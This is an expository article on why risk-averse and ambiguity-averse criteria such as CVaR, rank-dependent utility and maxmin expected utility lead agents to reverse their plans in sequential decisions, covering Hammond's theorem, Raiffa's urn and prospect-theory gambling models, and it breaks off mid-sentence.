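# Dynamic inconsistency of risk-averse and ambiguity-averse objectives in sequential decisions

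## What it means for an agent to reverse its own plan

Dynamic inconsistency is a conflict between the plan an agent makes and its preferences while carrying the plan out. The agent compares complete plans for a series of decisions and picks the one it ranks highest. At a later decision it ranks a different continuation higher, even though the plan accounted for everything that has happened since. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the problem in economics to Robert Strotz, who in 1956 described a consumer who abandons a spending plan because their tastes change over time. An agent that applies the same criterion throughout can also reverse its plan, because of how the criterion treats chance.

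An agent that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of what each outcome is worth to it, makes the choice it planned when the time comes, as Sarin and Wakker (1998) note in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*. Other criteria do not guarantee this, and several are widely used. Banking regulation treats conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, as a gold standard, according to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025). Economists use rank-dependent utility to model people who give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities, and worst-case rules for people who do not trust any single set of probabilities.

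### Trees, states and policies

A decision tree shows choices and chance events in the order they occur. Squares mark the nodes where the agent chooses, circles mark chance events, and every path ends in an outcome. In Sarin and Wakker's example, a firm decides whether to produce something, learns whether the unit cost is high or low, and then makes a marketing decision whose result depends on market size. A plan for this tree specifies a choice at every choice node the firm might reach, including nodes it may not reach because of how chance events turn out.

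The firm can use the tree in two ways. It can rank whole plans before anything has happened and then follow the best one without revising it. Or it can take a first step, wait for the cost figure, and choose again at the node it has reached. Whether the two procedures lead to the same behaviour depends on the firm's criterion, not just on the tree.

Control theorists and machine-learning researchers usually write sequential problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state x and collects a reward r(x, a). The system then moves to a new state y with probability q(y | x, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) distinguishes policies that may use the entire history from Markovian policies, which depend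 only on the current state and the time, and stationary policies, which depend only on the state. The process can be drawn as a decision tree with one choice node for each history, and many nodes can share a state.

For the expected sum of discounted rewards, the stationary policies are enough. Under some continuity and compactness conditions the best achievable value V satisfies the Bellman equation

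V(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + β · Σ_y q(y | x, a) · V(y) },

where the discount factor β lies below 1, and an agent that takes a maximising action in every state does as well as any history-dependent policy could. The same function V ranks plans at the start and continuations later, which leaves no room for a disagreement between the two. The CVaR of the total reward has no such luck: the best policy for it may depend on the history.

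### What the agent maximises

Let X stand for the final outcome of a plan, say the total reward, with possible values x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Expected utility is

E[u(X)] = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A concave utility function u makes the agent cautious because each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate risk aversion with a choice between 50 for certain and a 5% chance of 1,000. Both are worth 50 on average, but most people take the certain 50.

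CVaR at level λ is the mean of the worst share λ of outcomes. For rewards, *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) defines it by a formula equivalent to

CVaR_λ(X) = max over c of { c − E[(c − X)⁺] / λ },

where (c − X)⁺ is the shortfall of X below c, or zero if there is none. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome. An agent with this criterion worries about the bad tail and is wholly indifferent to how good the good outcomes are. The 5% chance of 1,000 has a CVaR of zero at every level up to 0.95, and it would still have a CVaR of zero if the prize were a million.

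Rank-dependent utility (RDU) keeps the utility function and adds a second function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1:

RDU(X) = u(x₁) + Σ w(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed over i = 2, …, n.

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, the minimum it is sure to get, and adds each improvement in utility multiplied by a weight w(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If w(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If w is convex, improvements are weighted by less than their probability, which is a form of pessimism. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) cites Menahem Yaari's 1987 theorem that, with linear utility, an increasing convex weighting function makes the agent strongly risk averse. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of the same form, risk-weighted expected utility. According to the Stanford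 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, her weighting function represents how willing a person is to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad.

The two functions are separate sources of caution. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) assigns attitude toward wealth to the utility function and attitude toward risk to the weighting function. An expected-utility agent with u(x) = √x finds the earlier 5% chance of 1,000 as good as (0.05 × √1,000)² = 2.5 for certain. An agent with linear utility and w(p) = p² also values it at 0.05² × 1,000 = 2.5. If both agents also receive a sure 100, the square-root agent values the package at about 124.5. The gamble is now worth about 24.5 to this agent, because it minds the risk less when it is richer. The other agent values the package at 102.5, so the gamble is still worth 2.5 to it.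 This agrees with a theorem in *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013): in the rank-dependent class, a sure bonus raises the value of every gamble by exactly the amount of the bonus only if utility is linear or exponential.

All these formulas take the probabilities as known. Decision theorists speak of risk in that case, and of ambiguity (or simply uncertainty) where the agent does not know the probabilities. A common way to model ambiguity is to give the agent a set C of probability distributions, its priors, in place of a single one. Maxmin expected utility ranks a plan by

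min over P in C of E_P[u(X)],

its expected utility under the least favourable prior. Alpha-maxmin mixes the two extremes:

α · min over P in C of E_P[u(X)] + (1 − α) · max over P in C of E_P[u(X)].

Suppose a bet pays 100 with a probability that could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. With linear utility, a maxmin agent values the bet at 30, and an alpha-maxmin agent that puts a weight of α = 0.75 on the worst case values it at 37.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes maxmin as simple to use but arguably much too cautious, since it depends only on the lowest expected utility. The weight α can represent pessimism about the unknown probabilities or a degree of caution.

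### How the criteria are related

These rules overlap more than their separate literatures suggest. Alpha-maxmin with α = 1 is maxmin, and either rule with a single prior is expected utility. CVaR belongs to two of the families at once. It is rank-dependent utility with linear u and the weighting function

w(p) = max(0, (p − (1 − λ)) / λ),

which is zero until p exceeds 1 − λ and then climbs in a straight line to 1. It is also a worst-case expectation, the lowest mean of X over all distributions whose density against the true one is at most 1/λ. In a finite problem this means that no outcome may have more than 1/λ times its true probability.

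In a small example of the equivalence, a plan pays 0 with probability 0.1, 50 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.6, and λ is 0.2.

- Averaged directly, the worst fifth consists of the whole 0.1 at 0 and another 0.1 at 50, so CVaR is 25. (The ordinary mean is 75.)
- By ranks, w(0.9) = 0.5 and w(0.6) = 0. The step from 0 to 50 counts half and the step from 50 to 100 not at all, which again makes 25.
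- In the worst-case form, probabilities may grow at most fivefold. The least favourable distribution raises the outcome 0 to probability 0.5, puts the remaining 0.5 on 50 and leaves nothing for 100. Its mean is 25.

All coherent risk measures, including CVaR, have the worst-case form. Financial mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it satisfies a short list of axioms, among them that pooling two positions never creates extra risk and that doubling a position doubles its risk. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) states the general theorem that a measure is coherent exactly when it is a worst-case expectation over some closed convex set of distributions, called the "risk envelope". A coherent risk measure therefore has the same mathematical form as maxmin expected utility with linear utility, so what happens to a set of priors when news arrives is relevant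 to CVaR too. But the maxmin agent's set describes what it does not know, whereas the CVaR agent may know the true distribution perfectly, and its set describes only how much it minds bad outcomes.

Conventions differ across this literature. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define CVaR with the opposite sign, as a risk to minimize. *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) applies the weighting function to probabilities accumulated from the worst outcome upward. Such a function h corresponds to w(p) = 1 − h(1 − p) here. CVaR's h(p) = min(p/λ, 1) therefore becomes the w above, and pessimism appears as a concave h instead of a convex w.

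### Dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks best at the start is still ranked best at every later point the plan can reach. Researchers who study risk measures call the same idea "time consistency". A reversal is inconsistent even when the agent has learned something new, because the plan already covered what it might learn. For example, the firm's plan already included an instruction for what to do if its unit cost turned out to be low.

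Consequentialism, in the sense used for decision trees, requires that a choice at a node depend only on what can still happen from there. The firm that has learned that its cost is low should choose as it would if it had started in that position, regardless of what it would have earned or lost on the high-cost branch. The principle ignores only branches that did not occur, so the agent can still count what it has already received. A saver with a concave utility function may well invest differently after a good year than after a bad one, since the good year's earnings are part of every outcome she can still reach.

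An agent that applies its criterion afresh at each node, to the prospects that remain, obeys consequentialism by construction, but it may not be consistent. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) warns that applying the same static risk measure in each period to the remaining payoff can give time-inconsistent evaluations. This happens because a static criterion is a function of the whole distribution of returns as seen from the first step, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes, and an agent at a later node considers only part of that distribution.

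Under reduction, only the overall probabilities of final outcomes matter. A 50% chance of winning a ticket that has a 20% chance of a prize is as good as a 10% chance of the prize. Lotito uses Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's version of the axiom, in which the agent multiplies the probabilities by the ordinary rules. The axiom rules out caring about when the uncertainty resolves or in how many stages. Caring about this is not obviously foolish, since Sarin and Wakker quote David Kreps, who thought that timing can matter for psychological reasons even to someone who has no use for the information.

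Each of the three principles seems reasonable on its own, but an agent that accepts all three in every decision tree must satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Criteria that violate this axiom therefore violate at least one of the principles in some tree.

Non-exponential discounting produces another kind of reversal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a person plans to save for retirement but spends each contribution because they come to prefer a small immediate pleasure to a larger distant one. This reversal happens as time passes and needs no chance event, whereas reversals under CVaR, RDU and the ambiguity rules happen when chance events resolve and can occur without discounting.

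### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A small firm has a new product that will probably turn out too expensive to make, in which case the owner will drop it and earn nothing. If the cost turns out low, she can license the design for a fixed sum or sell the product herself, which should bring in more but carries a slight risk of earning nothing. Before she learns the cost, she prefers the plan of selling it herself, because she will most likely earn nothing anyway and the larger profit seems worth a little more risk of that. Once she learns that the cost is low, she can be certain of the licence fee. The slight risk of earning nothing now matters much more to her than it did before, and she would rather license.

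A naive owner does not foresee that she will change her plan. She develops the product intending to sell it herself, then licenses it instead. She has carried out the plan that she ranked lower of the two at the start.

A sophisticated owner predicts her later choice and rejects every plan she would not follow. She therefore rules out selling the product herself unless she can commit to it in advance. If a distributor offers, for a fee, a sales contract that she cannot cancel, she may sign it before the cost is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ulysses in the same way. He has himself tied to the mast and accepts the humiliation because he knows what he would do once he heard the sirens. Lotito counts the sophisticated agent as avoiding dynamic inconsistency because it always does what it finally planned. Its preferences are still inconsistent in the sense defined above.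 The owner would abandon the plan she liked best at the start, and she would pay the distributor's fee only to prevent that.

A resolute owner pays no fee and sells the product herself, because that was the plan. Judged from the start, she does best. In Edward McClennen's 1990 model, the agent treats her initial evaluation as settling the later choice, even where she would now prefer something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is hard to reconcile with the idea of a preference. If the owner really prefers the licence, all things considered, it is unclear what could lead her to refuse it, and if she cares about keeping to her plans, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. The objection has less force against Mark Machina's 1989 version, which drops consequentialism. There, the risk she ran of the high-cost branch still counts in her evaluation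 after that branch has failed to occur. She therefore still prefers to sell the product herself at the later node, so keeping to the plan doesn't go against her preferences.

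## Why giving up the independence axiom produces reversals

The preferences of the owner who plans to sell her product herself and then licenses it violate the independence axiom. Under the axiom, an agent that prefers p to q also prefers p mixed with a third lottery r to q mixed with r in the same proportion. The owner prefers the sure licence fee (p) to the risky profit (q), but she prefers the profit when both are mixed with a large chance of earning nothing (r). For any violation of the axiom, one can draw a tree like hers in which an agent that chooses afresh at each node reverses its plan.

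### From three principles to the axiom

Let p, q and r be any lotteries, and suppose the agent would pick p over q if offered only those two. A decision tree begins with a chance event. With probability t > 0, the agent reaches a choice between p and q. Otherwise, it receives r.

1. By consequentialism, the agent also prefers p at the choice node. Neither r nor t can make a difference there, because r belongs to a branch that did not occur.
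2. By dynamic consistency, the agent ranks the plan of taking p above the plan of taking q at the start. If it ranked the plan of taking q at least as high, that plan would have to remain among the best at the node, where the agent in fact prefers p.
3. By reduction, the agent judges the two plans as it would judge the single-stage lotteries t·p + (1 − t)·r and t·q + (1 − t)·r. It therefore prefers the mixture containing p.

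The argument works for every r and every t, so the agent obeys independence. If preferences are continuous, an agent who is indifferent between p and q is also indifferent between their mixtures with r. The slightest improvement to either p or q makes the agent prefer the mixture that contains it, so neither original mixture can be strictly better.

The same steps can be used to construct a reversal. An agent that violates independence may prefer p to q, but prefer a mixture containing q to the same mixture with p in place of q. If it accepts reduction, it plans at the start of the tree to take q. If it also accepts consequentialism, it takes p when it reaches the node where it chooses between them.

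### Raiffa's urn

The best-known violation of independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to make two choices. The first is between a sure $1 million and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. People most commonly choose the sure million in the first and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function can produce this pattern, because preferring the sure million requires 0.11·u($1M) to exceed 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u(0), and preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires the opposite.

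Lotito retells how in 1968 Howard Raiffa turned the two choices into a decision in stages. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the agent draws an orange ball, it receives a prize Q. If it draws a white one, it chooses between $1 million for certain (A) and a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise (B). At 8:55 the agent announces what it would choose after a white ball, at 9:00 it draws a white ball, and at 9:05 it makes the actual choice. Raiffa asked his readers whether the choice at 9:05 would depend on Q, and whether the announcement at 8:55 would differ from that choice.

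Anyone who answers no to both questions cannot have Allais's pattern of preferences. When Q is $1 million, announcing A means taking the sure million, and announcing B means taking the lottery with three outcomes. When Q is nothing, A gives an 11% chance of $1 million and B a 10% chance of $5 million. An agent with the common preferences therefore announces A if Q is $1 million and B if Q is nothing. By 9:05 the orange balls no longer matter to a consequentialist, who compares A and B on their own and so makes the same choice in both trees. The agent therefore reverses its announced choice in one of them, either the tree where Q is nothing (if it takes A) or the tree where Q is $1 million (if it takes B).

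Raiffa's questions test consequentialism and dynamic consistency. The argument also relies, less explicitly, on reduction when it replaces Allais's single-stage lotteries with the urn's two-stage plans.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond made the argument general. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, starts from behaviour instead of preferences. His agent has a rule that marks at least one option as acceptable at every choice node of every tree. He assumes the following about the rule:

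- It covers every logically possible finite tree whose outcomes lie in a given domain.
- If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees are shaped.
- The rule gives the same advice at a node whether the agent treats the rest of the tree as a continuation or as a new problem.
- Small changes in the probabilities never make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable.

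An agent satisfies all four conditions exactly when it maximises expected utility. Without the continuity condition, the agent still has a ranking that obeys independence, but a utility function may not exist. For example, someone might first minimise the probability of dying and consider money only to break ties. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, stresses that he proves a preference ordering exists, whereas earlier theories assumed one. He also removes branches with probability zero because they would cause trouble in their continuations.

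Hammond's "consistency" is the third condition, which most economists now call consequentialism. His "consequentialism" is the second condition, which covers both dynamic consistency and reduction. An agent that announces a binding choice before Raiffa's draw can achieve the same distributions of prizes as an agent that chooses after it, so the second condition requires both agents to end up with the same distribution. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) restates the theorem with reduction as a separate assumption. If an agent has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking and accepts reduction and consequentialism, it is dynamically consistent exactly when it obeys independence.

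### When the probabilities are unknown

The sure-thing principle is the counterpart to independence in Leonard Savage's theory of choice, where agents are not given probabilities. Under this principle, if two acts have the same results whenever an event E fails to occur, the preference between them must not depend on those shared results. The derivation is like the earlier one, using a tree in which the agent chooses between f and g if E occurs and receives h if it does not. Consequentialism makes h irrelevant to the choice at the node, and dynamic consistency then makes it irrelevant to the ranking of the two plans. Reduction is replaced by the assumption that the agent judges a plan only by the outcome it gives in each state of the world, regardless of the order in which news arrives. Sarin and Wakker call a condition of this kind invariance.

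The maxmin rule violates the principle. Suppose three firms are bidding for a contract. Firm 1 wins with probability 0.3, firm 2 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and firm 3 in all remaining cases. A maxmin agent with linear utility values a bet that pays 100 if firm 1 wins at 30, and the same bet on firm 2 at 20. Now let both bets also pay 100 if firm 3 wins. The value of the bet on firm 1 rises to 50, since it loses only if firm 2 wins, which has a probability of at most 0.5. The value of the bet on firm 2 rises to 70. The agent now prefers the bet on firm 2, even though the same payment was added to both bets.

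If the agent first learns whether firm 3 has won and then chooses between the other two, it is in the same position as the agent with Raiffa's urn. It plans to bet on firm 1 when a win by firm 3 pays nothing, and on firm 2 when such a win pays 100. Once it learns that firm 3 has lost, it faces the same choice in both cases, so an agent that ignores what a win by firm 3 would have paid must reverse one of the two plans.

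Hammond's theorem extends to decision trees in which the agent does not know the probabilities. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* derives a single subjective probability distribution for such an agent if it also chooses the same way wherever the state does not affect what it receives, and if the same consequences, including at least three that it ranks differently, are available in every state.

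### What each kind of agent gives up

Take Raiffa's urn with Q equal to nothing, and an agent with Allais's preferences that would choose the sure million if offered A and B on their own. It has to give up one of the three principles here, and it could handle the urn in four ways:

| Agent | Announces at 8:55 | Takes at 9:05 | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | B | B | Consequentialism |
| Naive | B | A | Dynamic consistency |
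| Sophisticated | A, although it ranks B higher | A | Dynamic consistency |
| Nested | A, which it ranks higher | A | Reduction |

The resolute agent takes B at 9:05 because of a branch that did not occur. McClennen defends this policy, and so does Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). An agent that uses nested evaluation starts at the end of the tree. It replaces the choice after a white ball with its value, $1 million, and then values an 11% chance of that amount. At 8:55 this agent ranks A higher, although it would prefer B's overall odds to A's if both were offered as single draws.

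The sophisticated agent and the nested agent make the same choices in this tree, and the literature disagrees about how to classify the sophisticated one. Lotito holds that it gives up reduction, since it accepts a 10% chance of $5 million in a single lottery but rejects the same chance when it comes in two stages. Etchart-Vincent holds that it gives up dynamic consistency. Her classification is better, because the sophisticated agent, like the owner with her distributor, would pay at 8:55 for a contract that forces it to take B. The nested agent wouldn't pay for that contract, though it might pay to have the two stages merged into one draw.

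Each choice has practical drawbacks. An agent that accepts consequentialism can solve a tree backward, one node at a time. A resolute agent may have to compare whole plans, and a tree with ten possible situations and two options in each has 1,024 plans. Dropping reduction makes the probabilities in a tree harder to calculate. Etchart-Vincent suspects this is why few researchers had taken that approach by 2002, even though people often violate reduction in experiments. She also cites the few experiments on choice in stages, in which people largely respected consequentialism and systematically violated dynamic consistency. These results are evidence about how people behave, so they don't settle which principle people should drop.

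### Weakening consequentialism

An agent may not have to drop a principle entirely. In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) keep dynamic consistency and reduction and ask how much consequentialism can remain. They reason that if past risks matter because of disappointment or relief, those risks should not matter when there is nothing to be disappointed or relieved about. Suppose an option p is as good as anything the agent could get from the whole tree, and p is still available at a later node where every other option was also available from the start. Weak consequentialism requires that choosing p at this node be acceptable.

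The rank-dependent agent with linear utility and w(p) = p² fails even this requirement. It is indifferent between 25 for certain and a ticket with an even chance of 100 or nothing, because 0.5² × 100 = 25. It can take the 25 now or toss a coin. Tails gives it the ticket, and heads gives it a choice between 25 and the ticket. If it plans to take the ticket after heads, it is certain to end up with the ticket, so the plan is worth 25. If it plans to take the 25 after heads, it faces 0, 25 and 100 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which are worth

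0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75.

To stay dynamically consistent, the agent has to refuse the 25 after heads, even though the same 25 was as good as anything available at the start.

The reversal occurs because this agent considers a mixture of two equally good lotteries worse than either one. Preferences satisfy betweenness if any such mixture is exactly as good as the two lotteries. In a diagram of lotteries over three prizes, betweenness makes the indifference curves straight lines, as they are for expected utility, but they need not be parallel. Gul and Lantto prove that weak consequentialism and betweenness are equivalent for a dynamically consistent agent who has continuous preferences and prefers better prizes.

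Gul and Lantto also prove that both are equivalent to a condition that lets an agent plan different branches separately. Suppose a commuter considers two plans tied for best: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Then driving in the rain and walking in the sun must also be among the best plans. An agent who meets this condition can find a good choice with little computation. Each round of Gul and Lantto's procedure calculates one expected utility per remaining lottery and halves the range in which the best lottery's sure equivalent can lie. With prizes between 0 and 1,000, ten rounds leave only lotteries worth within about 1 of the best.

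Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows some preferences that violate it, including Allais's. But CVaR violates betweenness too. At λ = 0.5, it values a sure 50 and a 75% chance of 100 at 50 each, but an even mixture of the two at only 37.5. Gul and Lantto regard betweenness as the right restriction on any theory of rational choice that is to extend to decision trees, which would still exclude CVaR and rank-dependent utility. When they wrote, the experimental evidence on whether people satisfy betweenness was inconclusive.

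### Which rules can apply at every stage

Sarin and Wakker keep consequentialism and dynamic consistency within a given decision tree, but allow the agent to evaluate the tree differently if its events are reordered. They also require sequential consistency, which means that if an agent uses rules from one family, such as rank-dependent utility, at every node, its resulting ranking of whole plans must belong to that family too. Otherwise the agent's reasons for adopting the family's axioms would apply at each node but not to the plan as a whole.

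Rank-dependent utility usually fails this demand. Suppose a coin toss leads, after heads, to an even chance of 100 or 0 and, after tails, to an even chance of 60 or 20. At every stage the agent gives weight 0.4 to the better of two equally likely prospects and 0.6 to the worse. Heads is worth 40 and tails 36, so the outcome 100 gets weight 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the 100 is reduced to 80, heads is worth 32 and becomes the worse branch, so the weight on its better outcome rises to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A rank-dependent rule for whole plans would keep that weight the same, because the ranking of the four outcomes has not changed.

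The jump disappears if the agent evaluates the coin toss by expected utility. The best outcome after heads then has weight 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in both cases. Sarin and Wakker prove that rank-dependent utility allows no other solution, so the agent may depart from expected utility only in the last stage. Their result covers the wider version of the family in which an agent attaches weights directly to events, so equally probable events can have different weights.

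With betweenness preferences, by contrast, the agent may depart from expected utility only in the first stage, because otherwise its ranking within a branch would shift with what it could have received on other branches. Gul and Lantto judge betweenness more favourably, which is compatible with this restriction because they let the choice at a node depend to some extent on other branches. Weighted utility, a special case of betweenness in which the weight on an outcome depends on how good it is, allows no departure from expected utility.

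Maxmin works best, because an agent can apply it at every node, with a separate set of priors for each, and the resulting ranking of plans is still a maxmin ranking. This requires the set of priors for the whole tree to contain every combination of the probabilities allowed at the separate nodes. The worst case for the whole plan then consists of the worst cases at each node, since a lower value at any later node can only lower the value of the plan. In the contract example, the set lacks some of these combinations because firm 2's chance and firm 3's chance always add up to 0.7. Sarin and Wakker leave open how the mixture of worst and best cases would perform.

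This is consistent with Hammond's proof, which requires the principles to hold in every tree, including trees that reveal the events in a different order. A set of priors that works for one order generally does not work for another. An agent that follows the principles in both trees and gives corresponding plans the same value must maximize expected utility.

### Rationality or description

Dynamic consistency compares an agent's earlier and later rankings within a single problem, whereas consequentialism and reduction each equate two problems that look different. Whether a rational agent has to treat those problems as the same depends on whether a list of outcomes and probabilities omits anything the agent may reasonably care about.

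Machina objects, in words that Gul and Lantto quote, that consequentialism is "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability" that agents like his reject. If so, the argument assumes its conclusion. The objection is only partly right, because consequentialism rules out the kind of dependence between branches that such agents display but does not imply independence by itself. The nested agent accepts consequentialism in every tree and still has Allais's preferences between single-stage lotteries.

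Hammond replies to critics by counting anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and the way the decision came about, as part of its consequences. Winning nothing after passing up a sure million would then be a different outcome from just winning nothing, and Allais's preferences would no longer violate independence. But the theorem also assumes that any outcome in the domain can appear in any tree. "Nothing, after passing up a sure million" would have to appear in trees that never offered a million, where it makes no sense. If Hammond excludes those trees, the proof may lose the ones it needs. He could instead keep outcomes simple enough to appear anywhere, but then consequentialism and reduction become substantive claims about what an agent may care about.

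Describing outcomes more richly, for example by including regret, does little to explain reversals by agents that use CVaR in practice. A bank that measures the CVaR of its total return has chosen to count only money, so it cannot explain a reversal by regret that its measure leaves out. The same holds for an algorithm that maximises the CVaR of a sum of rewards.

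## How rank-dependent weights change when a branch is reached

An agent with rank-dependent utility weights each outcome by its rank among all the plan's possible outcomes. When a chance event rules out one branch, the remaining outcomes take new ranks, and their weights change relative to one another. An expected-utility agent instead multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, so its preferences among the remaining options stay the same.

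Suppose an agent has u(x) = x and w(p) = p². A fair coin pays it 10 on heads. On tails, the agent chooses between 4 for sure and a fair gamble on 0 or 10. Before the toss, it values its two plans as follows.

- If it plans to gamble, it gets 10 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise, which is worth 0.75² × 10 = 5.625.
- If it plans to take the 4, it gets at least 4 and has an even chance of 10, which is worth 4 + 0.5² × 6 = 5.5.

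The agent therefore plans to gamble. But after tails the gamble is worth only 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, so the agent takes the 4. A naive agent thus carries out the plan it valued at 5.5. A sophisticated agent would pay up to 0.125 before the toss to commit itself to the gamble, and a trader might try to exploit either agent.

Before the toss, a win in the gamble shares the top rank with the 10 from heads. The win adds w(0.75) − w(0.5) = 0.3125 to the weight on 10, while the outcome 0 has weight 1 − w(0.75) = 0.4375. The win therefore has about 42% of the combined weight on the gamble's two outcomes. After tails, it has only 25%. Before the toss, the agent plans to choose the gamble over any sure payment below about 4.17. After tails, it chooses the gamble only over payments below 2.5, so it reverses its plan for every sure payment between 2.5 and about 4.17.

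The shift comes from the slope of w, which rises from 0 at the best ranks to 2 at the worst. While heads is still possible, its payoff of 10 takes up the best half of the ranks. The outcomes after tails fall in the worse half, where the slope varies only between 1 and 2. Once heads is ruled out, those outcomes cover the full range of ranks, so the agent gives the best of them very little weight. CVaR, a special case of rank-dependent utility, allows the same kind of shift.

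### What the other branch has to pay

The reversal depends on what the agent would have received on heads:

| Heads pays | Value of planning to gamble | Value of planning to take 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.625 | 4 |
| 9.5 | 5.375 | 5.375 |
| 10 | 5.625 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 28.125 | 28 |

If heads pays nothing, the reversal disappears. The gamble plan is worth 0.25² × 10 = 0.625 and the safe plan 0.5² × 4 = 1, so the agent plans to take the 4 and does so. The agent plans to gamble only if heads pays more than 9.5. Above 10, the heads payment has the top rank in both plans, so raising it adds the same amount to each and the difference stays at 0.125.

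With w(p) = p², reaching a node never reverses the agent's preference there if the other branch pays the worst possible outcome. This is because w(pq) = w(p) × w(q), so the chance of reaching the node scales the value of every option there equally. Most weighting functions lack this property. For example, the owner who planned to sell her product herself and then licensed it could have linear utility and the convex function w(p) = (e³ᵖ − 1)/(e³ − 1). Suppose her cost turns out low with probability 0.2, the licence pays 80, and selling the product herself pays 100 with probability 0.9. Beforehand, she values the plan to sell at 3.75 and the plan to license at 3.45. Once she knows the cost is low, she values selling at 72.7 and the licence at 80.

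### A plan that improves a bad bet

Experiments often find an inverse-S weighting function, concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones. People with such a function overweight unlikely extreme outcomes, both good and bad. *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time* (Hu, Jin and Zhou, 2020) describes a price that moves ten times, each time up or down with equal probability. At the start, the highest final price has a probability of about 0.001, which the agent greatly overweights. With one step left, that probability is either one half or zero, so the agent no longer has a small probability to overweight.

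Two coin tosses are enough to produce a reversal. Let utility be linear, and let w(0.25) = 0.30 and w(0.5) = 0.42, values close to the curve that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992. The agent can bet 10 on a fair coin and, after seeing the result, bet 10 again.

- A single bet is worth −10 + 0.42 × 20 = −1.6, so the agent would refuse it on its own.
- If the agent plans to bet again only after a win, it faces −10, 0 and 20 with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This plan is worth −10 + 0.42 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 = 0.2, so it accepts the first bet.

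If a naive agent wins the first bet, it can keep 10 or make the second bet, which would leave it with 0 or 20 and is worth 0.42 × 20 = 8.4, so it keeps the 10. If it loses, it stops as planned. Either way, it has made only the first bet, which it would have refused if offered alone. The plan made that bet attractive by combining a limited loss with a small chance of a large gain, a pattern called positive skew.

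### Gamblers who stay too long

Barberis (2012), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, studies this mechanism under Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, which combines rank-dependent weights with a reference point that separates gains from losses. Losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion), and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity). The agent weights gains and losses separately, starting from the most extreme outcome on each side and moving toward the reference point.

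Barberis's gambler can make up to five fair bets and measures gains and losses against their wealth on entering the casino. The problem has no closed-form solution, so Barberis calculated the value of every strategy the five bets allow, for more than 8,000 combinations of the theory's parameters. For a wide range of parameters, the gambler enters even though the bets have no skew and an expected value of zero or less. The gambler typically plans to leave after losing and keep playing after winning, but a naive gambler then tends to do the opposite.

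Ebert and Strack prove in *Until the Bitter End* that a naive prospect-theory agent never stops betting when there is no limit on the number of bets.

A gambler who bets 1 at a time on a fair coin illustrates their argument. The gambler weights probabilities using Tversky and Kahneman's functions, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses, and counts losses 2.25 times as much as equal gains. For simplicity, the gambler has no diminishing sensitivity to the size of gains or losses.

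1. A single bet is worth about 0.42 − 2.25 × 0.45 = −0.59, so the gambler would refuse it on its own.
2. The gambler can plan to leave when it is 1 down or 19 up. In a fair game, it reaches 19 first with probability 1/20. Since w⁺(0.05) is about 0.13 and w⁻(0.95) about 0.85, this plan is worth 0.13 × 19 − 2.25 × 0.85 = 0.56.
3. Suppose it falls to 1 down. Leaving now is worth −2.25. A new plan, to leave at 2 down or 18 up, is worth 0.13 × 18 − 2.25 × 0.85 × 2 = −1.49. The gambler stays.
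4. It finds a similar plan better than leaving at every later level, including 19 up, and keeps playing until it has nothing left to bet.

Ebert and Strack's general result rests on three main assumptions. The agent must be naive. It must always be able to construct a small, positively skewed gamble, which is possible if its wealth or the asset price moves continuously and at random and there is no deadline. And its probability weighting must be strong enough relative to its loss aversion. Let λ here be the greatest ratio, over all wealth levels, between the value of a tiny loss and that of an equally tiny gain. They require some probability p for which

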